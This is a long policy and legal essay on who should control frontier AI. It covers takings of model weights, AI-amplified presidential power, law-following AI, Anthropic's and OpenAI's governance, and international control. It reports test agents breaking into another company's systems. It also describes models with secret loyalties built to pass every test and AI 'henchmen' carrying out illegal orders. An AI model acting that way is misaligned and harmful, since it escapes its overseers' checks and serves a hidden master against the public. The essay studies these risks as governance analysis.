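The government might want only the model. Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for AI companies' intellectual property. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. Patents cover only some AI inventions, and courts may not treat patents as property under the Takings Clause. Trade secrets do count as property under the Clause because of the Monsanto ruling.

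The amount the government owed would depend on what it did with the weights. If officials copied Claude's weights to a military data center and kept them secret, Anthropic could go on selling Claude, so its loss might be close to the license fee the Pentagon would otherwise have paid. If officials published the weights, they would destroy the trade secret, and the government would owe far more.

The government might owe no compensation if it deleted a model's weights in an emergency. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the owners had no right to compensation. The government could make a similar argument if it wiped a data center to stop an enemy from stealing a model. The argument would be harder to make if the government acted because the model might become dangerous in a year.

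Regulation can also amount to a taking if it goes too far. Courts ask whether a rule has eliminated all of the property's economic value. If not, they weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A six-month delay before release would probably not be a taking, because the developer could still sell its older models and release the new one later. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, recounts TikTok's takings argument against the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the owner could still sell the app.

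Elon Musk's company xAI has already brought a takings claim against a California law that makes AI developers publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed. Musser expects stronger claims if legislators demand more detail. He advises them to create a way for companies to claim compensation, so that a court has less reason to strike down a whole statute.

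### Taking what employees know

The government cannot take a researcher's knowledge the way it takes a building. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so officials could not simply order Anthropic's staff to keep working. Congress could try conscription, which the courts treat as an exception to that ban. It passed a law to draft doctors in 1950 and might do the same for machine learning engineers, though a draft could not force them to have good ideas.

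Much of what a lab needs is not written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, argues that a handful of researchers can decide whether a lab leads the field, and that many of them are rich enough to quit. In the post's imagined scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. A few senior people leave, the rest work more slowly, and investors become alarmed. The government then has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

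The scenario is plausible, but it assumes that researchers have somewhere better to go. If the government controlled every American lab, researchers would have to move abroad or leave the field. jhallard also points out that labs are trying to automate their own research. The staff's power to resist may therefore be temporary, because a lab that depended on 15 executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 researchers.

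### Whether the state could run a lab

Critics doubt that the government has the skill to run a frontier lab, and Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first funding for the research that led to the atomic bomb, and then got only $6,000. But the Manhattan Project relied on contractors to run major sites. The University of California operated Los Alamos, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. A state-owned AI lab could also be run under contract, keeping its managers and pay scales. Officials would then need less skill themselves, though they would still need to know enough to judge the contractor's work.

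Another objection is that state control would replace several controllers with one. Somin writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that competition limits AI companies' power, and that a government monopoly would make the technology more dangerous by concentrating it in politicians' hands. He asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to control the industry. Aschenbrenner replies that nobody checks the government's nuclear power by giving companies their own nuclear weapons. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, while AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI, whose board fired Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

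Aschenbrenner's reply is convincing about private arsenals but less convincing about the restraints on the government, which have always depended partly on its need for many people to cooperate. A president with a capable enough AI would need fewer soldiers and civil servants, and so would have to worry less about them refusing an order. Merging the labs, as Aschenbrenner expects, would increase this risk by leaving one system for a president to capture. Licensing several competing labs and holding golden shares in them would give the government a veto over the most dangerous decisions without giving it a monopoly.

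## The view that limits on government come first

James Madison wrote in 1788 that a constitution must first enable the government to control the people and then oblige it to control itself. People who put limits on government first think American officials already have plenty of power over AI companies and too few rules about how to use it. They worry most about a president who commands AGI, because he or she would need far less help from anyone else. They come from different political camps and include a former adviser in Trump's White House and people at the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

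### The unitary artificial executive

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. He says that none of them requires AGI and that all fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine.

Rozenshtein starts with emergencies. Presidents draw emergency powers from statutes such as IEEPA and from the Constitution, and courts have usually deferred to them, from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to Trump's travel bans. In practice, the main limit was that emergencies ended. Rozenshtein expects AI-enabled attacks to keep the country under constant threat. In his example, an attack on the power grid ends within 48 hours, but the network surveillance the president ordered in response stays in place. In his October 2025 lecture,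 he cited Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency powers. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in 2026, so judges defer less automatically than he suggested, at least when a president imposes taxes.

AI could also change how ordinary laws are enforced, because the government has never had enough staff to pursue every violation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to pursue a violation, since agencies have to ration their resources. An AI system that found every visa overstay and drafted the paperwork would remove much of the need to ration. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Rozenshtein thinks a president could read that as permission, or even an instruction, to enforce everything. Due process and equal protection challenges might fail,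 because the software could be more accurate and consistent than human officials. But Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would overlook minor cases, so the total punishment under full enforcement would be far more severe than Congress intended. His argument is stronger for detecting violations than for punishing them, because a person charged with a serious crime can still demand a jury, and Congress decides how many judges there are.

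AI would also let a president flood the country with messages. The First Amendment restricts the government's regulation of other people's speech but generally not its own. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a White House system shows a worried parent in Ohio fake crime statistics and the law student next door something different. He finds nothing in the case law that limits the volume of such messages. In his scenario, officials also persuade social media companies to bury news of congressional hearings. That would be legally riskier, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech. Congress has also long barred agencies from spending money on propaganda it has not authorized.

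Rozenshtein describes AI in national security with the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box", because nobody can fully explain the AI and the agencies using it work in secret. Courts already leave many military decisions to the president, and Congress depends on the executive for its information. In his example, a foreign AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. Three minutes later, an American system has disrupted the attacker's military networks, and the president learns of it at breakfast. The example doesn't entirely support his thesis, because the president had no more say in the counterattack than Congress did. AI of this kind would free the military from oversight without necessarily giving the president more control.

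### Control over three million employees

These changes would all expand what a president can do, while Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism would change who decides how the government uses its powers. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Supporters of the *unitary executive* theory conclude that the president must control everything the executive branch does, and recent Supreme Court rulings on firing officials have moved toward their view. But a president can have the right to fire people and still not know what nearly three million employees are doing each day. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

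Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve that problem for presidents. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and make officials check their decisions against it. Staff would regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct its mistakes. Presidents now have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could apply the president's views to smaller ones too, such as organic food labels. It would also make the other four mechanisms more powerful, because an emergency order could reach every agency at once, with no civil servants to delay or soften it.

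Current doctrine does little to prevent such a system and may even encourage it. The Supreme Court has defended presidential control partly by arguing that the whole nation elects the president. By that logic, a system that copied the president's preferences into every decision would make the government more democratic. Rozenshtein calls this conclusion absurd and wants judges and scholars to reconsider the theory that leads to it. He argues that slow, independent-minded officials may help protect the country from tyranny.

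The law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about this in Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences reliably enough, and cited a second American strike on a boat near Venezuela, which Trump said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would "absolutely" have ordered it, so even a close observer of presidents disagreed with Trump's own account of what he wanted. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn from arguing with one another and raise facts the president didn't know. Rozenshtein then settled for a smaller claim, that giving a president even 10 percent more power would matter a great deal. That claim is convincing, and it doesn't require a model to predict the president's decisions perfectly.

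### Officials and soldiers who refuse

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official fired the prosecutor, but the resignations caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, argues that such refusals have been a crucial check on power throughout history. It notes that soldiers have often refused to help with coups.

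AI could remove that check by replacing the people. Forethought describes a head of state who insists, as commander in chief, that military robots obey his orders. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. Someone could also build a *secret loyalty* into a system, so that it passed every test and later acted for the person it was secretly loyal to. A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack into the army's machines. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is as plausible a coup leader as a president or a general.

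These scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts at work such as weapons design and hacking, and the military ones mostly assume robots that can replace soldiers. The danger is closer in government offices, where most work is done on computers. For example, a president would not need robots to replace an election commission's staff with software that follows the president's orders.

Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. It also advises against merging AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers. Here it directly disagrees with Aschenbrenner, who expects the leading labs to merge. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks they would still stop opportunists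 who would seize power only if it were easy.

### Law-following AI

If governments replace officials with AI, one remedy is to make the AI refuse illegal orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. It calls agents that would obey any order "AI henchmen". The law usually restrains officials by punishing them afterwards, but immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to design agents that won't break the law in the first place.

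Today's AI models can read a statute and look up the cases, so programmers do not have to translate the law into code, as earlier scholars assumed they would. Such translation works for speed limits but not for a phrase like "unreasonable searches". O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, as it now does only on people and organizations. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces this idea to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who commits a crime for an employer remains responsible for it. The paper expresses more doubt about whether developers can make an AI's obedience to the law last. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that the government should verify an agent's obedience before giving it any public power. The proposal therefore depends on the quality of the tests, which a model with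 a secret loyalty would be built to pass.

The proposal also would not stop orders that are dangerous but legal. Dean Ball, who was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives an example on the economics podcast EconTalk (2026). Weather apps sell their users' location data, and national security law often does not count it as surveillance when an agency buys such data. Until now people were protected because agencies had too few analysts to study each person's movements. AI could do the work of millions of analysts, and a model that refused only illegal orders would comply, so preventing this would require a new statute.

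Congress could also control which AI systems the government uses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress list sensitive uses and ban AI from them by default. A president seeking an exception would have to submit a detailed plan, including the system's safeguards and permitted uses, and win approval. Enacting the ban would require a president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress would not have to act again to keep the ban in place, which suits a Congress that finds it hard to pass laws. A president would probably argue that the ban could not bind the commander in chief in wartime.

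### Property and official discretion

Ball's own case for limiting the government rests on private property. *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused its terms. He asks readers to imagine the military offering to buy everyone's Google search records and threatening to label Google a supply-chain risk if it refused. The government would pay, but Google could not set terms or refuse without being punished, and Ball thinks little would then be left of private property.

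He concedes that the administration "has a point" about companies putting policy limits on the military, and thinks the Pentagon probably should not have agreed to Anthropic's limits. But he thinks the Pentagon could have canceled the contract and written a procurement rule to keep such limits out of other contractors' classified work. His test is whether officials used the least restrictive means to reach their goal. He also thinks Anthropic should have refused to sell to the military until Congress had put the company's limits into law.

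EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's sanctions punished Anthropic for its public refusal and so violated the First Amendment, a claim now before the courts. EFF also objects to the export controls imposed on two Anthropic models that June, because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation, but wants rules that are "rational and evenhanded" and no more burdensome than public safety requires.

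The Cato Institute has the most specific proposals about procedure. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the government's voluntary testing "a licensing system in disguise". Outsiders did not know what had made Anthropic's models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and the company had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Londoño dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines but prefers it to secret bargaining because Congress defines the agency's powers. He wants a statute that covers only significant risks, requires officials to publish their reasons and lets companies appeal.

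Officials will find it harder to publish their reasons when those reasons describe a way to make a model write malware. They could publish a summary and give the details to a judge in private, as already happens with classified evidence. Passing the statute may be a bigger problem. After the November 2026 elections, Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) argued that the prospect of a presidential veto would push Congress toward lighter regulation of AI companies. Rozenshtein points out that presidents can also veto limits on their own power, so a veto could also block the safeguards Cato wants.

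### Whether limits on the state leave companies unchecked

Critics reply that focusing on government abuse leaves the companies free to do as they like. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, an article in the conservative magazine Chronicles, complains that commentators on the dispute hardly ever explain why private companies should be allowed to make such powerful AI. When Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, raised the familiar comparison with a privately built nuclear weapon, Ball thought the government had "a very fair point" about Anthropic's contract terms and saw some truth in the charge that the company was making public policy on its own.

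Ball's main answer is that companies do not have the state's monopoly on legitimate violence. Anthropic can refuse to sell someone a model but can't imprison them. This answer holds for now, but it would fail in one of Forethought's scenarios, in which a company's AI runs its factories and the chief executive orders them to build a drone army. Ball also says he might trust the president with AI if Calvin Coolidge were still in office, so his view depends partly on how badly he thinks American institutions have decayed.

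Companies may also check the president in a way that officials used to. Programmable Mutter's *Who Loses from the Anthropic Fight* argues that the Trump administration needs reliable AI companies to carry out its plans for the public sector, and that this dependence helps explain why it wants to discipline Anthropic. If software replaces civil servants, a supplier's refusal to cooperate could matter as much as an official's resignation once did. The drawback is that unelected executives would make that decision.

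Limits on officials need not weaken the state. A regulator that must publish its reasons and defend them in court can still ban a dangerous model, and a clear statute would give it firmer authority than an improvised order. The critics are right to worry that Congress might restrict the president's existing powers without replacing them. Londoño's preference for light regulation makes that outcome more likely.

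### Who decides when an AI refuses

The other reply is that when an AI refuses orders, it takes decisions away from elected officials and gives them to whoever trained it. If a president ordered a strike that Congress had not clearly authorized, and the military's AI judged it illegal, a developer's training choices could settle a dispute that lawyers have argued about for decades. Human officials also refuse orders, but they disagree with one another and refuse one at a time, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all refuse together and all be wrong.

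O'Keefe and colleagues answer that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. Legislatures and courts make the law, whereas a company's staff would choose the values. A model that never refused would not be neutral either, because it would leave every judgment about legality to the person giving the orders. The answer works well for an order to fire on peaceful protesters, which almost everyone would recognize as illegal, but less well where the law is unclear, because someone still has to train the model to prefer one reading.

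American military law offers a narrower rule, under which soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI that followed the same rule would leave disputed cases to courts and voters. Buying models from several developers, as Forethought suggests, would reduce the chance that one company's mistake decided the matter. Congress could also write the rule itself. The Frontier's *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan* discusses whether Congress will one day try to write the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character. A rule for every model would raise free speech objections, so it would be legally safer for Congress to set conditions only for the models the government buys.

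The narrow rule would help least in a constitutional crisis, when the president and Congress each insist that the other is breaking the law. Forethought raises this case but has no firm answer. Congress could instruct government systems to obey the most recent court order until a higher court reversed it. That would settle many disputes, but not those that played out before a court could rule.

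## The view that AI companies need constitutional limits

Before OpenAI had anything to sell, its founders worried about one person controlling AGI. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder, that part of OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one. They told Musk it would therefore be a bad idea to give OpenAI "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

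The political economist Andrew Hall quotes that email in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) and lists three things people mean by an AI dictatorship. A company could become too dominant for any government to regulate. A government could use AI to watch and control its people so closely that opposition became impossible. Or an AI could pursue its own goals without anyone being able to stop it. Hall wants constitutional limits on the companies themselves.

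AI companies already make choices that look political. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) points out that a handful of employees decide the values of models that billions of people use, sometimes for medical or financial advice. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that a company making such choices is telling the public to trust it with decisions that belong to the public. Hall adds that lawsuits, regulators and competitors can restrain a drug company but might not restrain a developer whose AI could outthink all of them, so he wants constitutional limits in place before anyone builds such an AI.

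That last argument is about a future company, because no AI company can yet defy a government, as Anthropic found when it faced export controls in June 2026. For now, the case for constitutional limits depends on the companies' influence over people.

### Why constitutional rights rarely bind companies

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the key clause of the Fourteenth, which courts have used to apply most rights to the states, begins "No State shall". In 1883 the Supreme Court relied on the Fourteenth's wording to strike down a federal law against racial discrimination in inns and theaters, and the state action doctrine comes from that ruling. The ban on slavery is a rare exception because it binds private parties as well as governments.

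Courts sometimes treat a private company as if it were the government. In the 1940s the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the town of Chickasaw, Alabama, including the streets, and paid the sheriff's deputy who policed it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature near the post office and refused to leave. An Alabama court convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), holding that a company that ran a town open to the public could not suppress speech there any more than an ordinary town could.

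The exception has stayed narrow. The Court extended it to a shopping center in 1968 and abandoned that extension in 1976. Under the modern *public function test*, the exception applies only if government has traditionally and exclusively done the job in question. Running elections qualifies, but supplying electricity does not, even when the state has given the utility a monopoly.

The Court applied the test strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public-access channels on a cable system. After showing a film that criticized it, the nonprofit suspended the film's two producers, who sued. Five justices ruled that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit, since private parties have always hosted other people's speech. The four dissenters thought the nonprofit had taken on the city's duties along with its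 job.

### Whether an AI company could qualify

An AI company's main business would almost certainly fail the public function test, because private people have always written letters, given advice and done research. If AGI did things nobody has done before, those would fail too, because government can't have traditionally performed them. The test is based on history and takes little account of how much people depend on a service.

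A constitutional claim against an AI company would be stronger if its model took over an official's work. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract was acting for the state. If a state hired OpenAI to decide who gets disability benefits, a rejected applicant could make a similar argument against OpenAI, and could in any case sue the officials who relied on its decision. Either suit would cover the decision about benefits but not how OpenAI trained the model.

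Government pressure can also turn private conduct into state action. If the FBI had Anthropic search users' chats for evidence, a defendant could raise the Fourth Amendment. That challenge would probably fail if Anthropic had searched the chats for its own reasons and then reported a crime. Government approval alone does not make a company a state actor, so a developer would not become one by sharing a model with federal testers before release.

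Government ownership might subject an AI company to constitutional limits. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, because Congress had created the railroad company for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. An AI lab that Congress nationalized in the same way would have to respect users' constitutional rights. A 5 percent government stake would not create that duty.

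Supporters of limits on AI companies should be wary of convincing courts that the companies are state actors. If Anthropic counted as the government, it probably could not ban users for hateful but lawful speech, and judges would end up supervising its safety rules case by case. Abiri wants to write new rules for companies rather than rely on the state action doctrine.

Courts elsewhere have found a middle way. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided the case of a football fan whom a private club had banned from stadiums nationwide. It held that an organizer who opens large events to everyone needs an objective reason to exclude someone, and must normally hear that person first. The fan lost because the club had sufficient reason. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court required Facebook to tell users before suspending them, explain why and let them respond. A German whose AI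 provider closed her account could build a case on these rulings.

American legislators can impose similar duties by statute. Congress banned discrimination in hotels and restaurants in 1964 under its power over commerce, and the Supreme Court upheld the law that year. The state action doctrine therefore limits Congress far less than it limits judges acting without a statute. Congress could require AI companies to give reasons and hear appeals before closing an account, much as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. The First Amendment would make it harder to dictate what a model may say.

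### Documents that train a model

Some AI companies have written documents that sound like constitutions. Anthropic trains its models on "Claude's Constitution", and OpenAI has a "Model Spec" that describes how its models should behave. Lawfare notes that the two differ in style, with Anthropic explaining at length what honesty is and why it matters instead of just ordering Claude to be honest. In the method Abiri describes, training rewards answers that fit the written principles and penalizes those that don't.

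A document like this can change what a model does without putting any legal duty on the company. Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. But if its executives wanted to retrain Claude to favor their preferred Senate candidates, they could rewrite the document first. Even if they didn't, a voter could not sue them for violating it. Hall calls the arrangement "enlightened absolutism" because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the rules and can change them at will. He compares it to Frederick the Great's Prussia, where the king was tolerant but his values did not bind his successors.

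Anthropic has already made large changes to Claude's constitution. The 2026 version dropped the earlier version's references to international human rights agreements, according to a *Science* article quoted on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but nobody outside the company had a vote on the change.

The historian Jill Lepore, in *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026), sees the document as part of a transfer of public responsibility from constitutional government to private firms. In *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, she recalls that Sam Altman read James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention in 2016. Altman said OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but the board never came about. The law professor Aziz Huq told Lepore that companies benefit from the confusion when they borrow public-sounding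 words without the mechanisms behind them. He also thinks the companies may be sincere, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*.

The critics are right that these documents are not law, but publishing them is still useful. Frazier points out that ordinary people can read them and argue about them, and that the companies have not explicitly equated them with the US Constitution. A legislature can also attach penalties to what a company publishes. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it may revise the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. The fine is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every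 eight minutes.

### Letting the public write the rules

Abiri would have the public write the document. Citizens would deliberate in assemblies, hearings and online consultations, and developers would be required or given strong incentives to train every frontier model operating in the country on the result. His plan also includes AI courts and a system for checking compliance. He wants to fix two weaknesses of AI authority: people can't see why a model reached a decision, and the model doesn't belong to any political community whose members could argue with it. He says published principles only partly fix the first, because the reasoning behind a single decision often stays hidden.

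He calls the plan a thought experiment. It assumes that training on principles works as developers say and that the state would run the process honestly. China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so a mandatory text can just as easily serve a government that doesn't want to hear from its citizens. A model with users in a hundred countries could also be subject to a hundred constitutions, and developers might respond by training separate versions or leaving small countries out.

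*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that permission matters more than drafting. It draws on early modern Protestant political thought, in which rulers held power by agreement with the communities they governed. Under this proposal, representative bodies would have to authorize any algorithm that allocates welfare or housing, and local bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils could refuse it. A tenant council could, for example, reject software that scored applicants for public housing. Individuals could also resist a system that threatened their freedom of conscience without first proving harm.

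This argument is persuasive for software that carries out public functions, but it applies much less to a developer training a model for private customers, since a tenant council has no jurisdiction over a training run. If every affected community had a veto over frontier models, any one could block a model that all the others wanted.

Frazier asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company, a question that both proposals raise. The familiar answer for a democratic legislature is that voters elect it and courts can review its laws. A citizens' assembly convened by a company has no such authority unless the company agrees by contract to obey it. Frazier's working group plans research on values, authority, technical methods and enforcement, but it has deliberately left the specific questions for other scholars to propose. It also takes seriously the possibility that no single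 set of values is correct, in which case the public might set only outer limits and allow different models within them.

Hall's proposal is more modest and could start sooner. An outside board of five to seven people would have a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations, and could delay a release by 90 days. Employees could trigger the delay by petition. A company afraid of falling behind could promise to accept the board once its rivals did. Anthropic has since taken a smaller step, which gives outsiders access but no power to delay a release. In October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had employee-like access and that Anthropic could not veto their reports.

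### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have tried to limit their own power through company law. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which lets its directors balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors only what Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "legal latitude". No one but shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, so a member of the public whom Claude harmed could not use that law. In a listed company, shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

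The October 2026 filing for Anthropic's share sale divides control between the seven co-founders and a trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' company holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they had just under a tenth of Anthropic. If they keep their pledges to give away 80 percent, they will own about 2 percent and still control the majority vote. A majority of the remaining founders decides how the Class F share votes, and if no majority agrees, it votes the way the public shareholders do. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two people could eventually decide its vote.

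The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees hold no stock in the company and choose their own successors. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), but a board they had chosen could replace the chief executive.

The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Without that seat, the trust would have filled only three of the board's seven. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees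 together can overrule the trust, and that the trust's members look more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

Investors have also had a way to bypass the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the experience of Ben & Jerry's explains this "kill switch". The ice cream company also had guardians who could override its owner, and in their view those guardians hurt investors and set back their own mission. The terms of Anthropic's trust were still undisclosed days before the filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), so the public could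 not check the details.

This structure makes it harder for one person to take over Anthropic, the risk that worried Brockman and Sutskever at OpenAI in 2017. It protects the public much less, because the founders, employees, investors and trustees all get their powers from documents the company adopted.

### OpenAI after its conversion

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation, which then held about 26 percent of the company, appoints and can remove the company's directors. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the conversion closed, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

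The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI's conversion go ahead. They had this power because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. These terms resemble constitutional limits more than anything in Anthropic's structure does, because elected or appointed officials outside the company can enforce them. The attorneys general could demand these terms only because OpenAI began as a charity, not as an ordinary startup.

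According to Fortune (2026), Fried argues that the conversion doesn't solve the underlying problem. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors of the company testified that Altman had misled them. Even a board that can stop a release depends on executives to tell it what the model can do.

### The East India Company

Britain has already had to deal with a company that became a government. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring provinces, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000 men. The British Treasury was slow to object, partly because the company paid it £400,000 a year from 1767.

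Parliament acted when the company ran out of money and asked for a loan, after a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis in London. It lent the company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which named a governor-general and a council of four, allowed for a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. The new system worked badly. Three of the councillors outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings, for about two years, and the court and the council fought over jurisdiction.

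Parliament tried again in 1784. It let the company keep its trade and make most of its own appointments, but a Board of Control in London could read and change the company's orders on war, revenue and government. That compromise lasted until the Indian rebellion of 1857. The next year Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

Parliament brought a company with its own army under public control, which counts against the idea that a powerful enough company must escape the law. But this took 85 years from the first act to the last, and Parliament intervened mainly when the company was short of money or had lost control. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so Congress is unlikely to get the same opportunity.

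Parliament also had regular chances to limit the East India Company, because the company's charter came up for renewal about every 20 years. Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to end first most of the company's monopoly and then its trade. Congress has no such chance with a Delaware corporation, whose charter normally never expires, but it could require the largest AI developers to hold federal charters with an end date. This would be a variation on Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 proposal to require federal charters for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

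None of these acts gave Indians a vote. The Board of Control answered to Parliament in London, as did the Crown's government of India after 1858. An American statute could likewise put Anthropic and OpenAI under public control without giving people in India who use their models any say.

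## The view that only international control can work

An American law cannot stop a lab in Hangzhou from training a model, so supporters of international control think any plan that relies on one country's law will fail. Suppose Congress banned training runs above a certain size and American labs obeyed. Developers abroad are only months behind the best public American models, so they might soon pass the point where the Americans had stopped. Congress would have given up the American lead without removing the danger, and members who expected that would vote against the ban.

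The problem is worse because AI models can be copied. Every new atomic bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, but a thief who steals a model's weights once can copy them repeatedly. A country with excellent laws could still face a model that leaked from a country with poor ones.

Accidents can cross borders too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, studied the breach. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But its most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which national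 law can require.

The word "only" is also too strong. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most frontier development, though the two rivals would have to trust each other's inspectors.

### Whether any law can govern a superior intelligence

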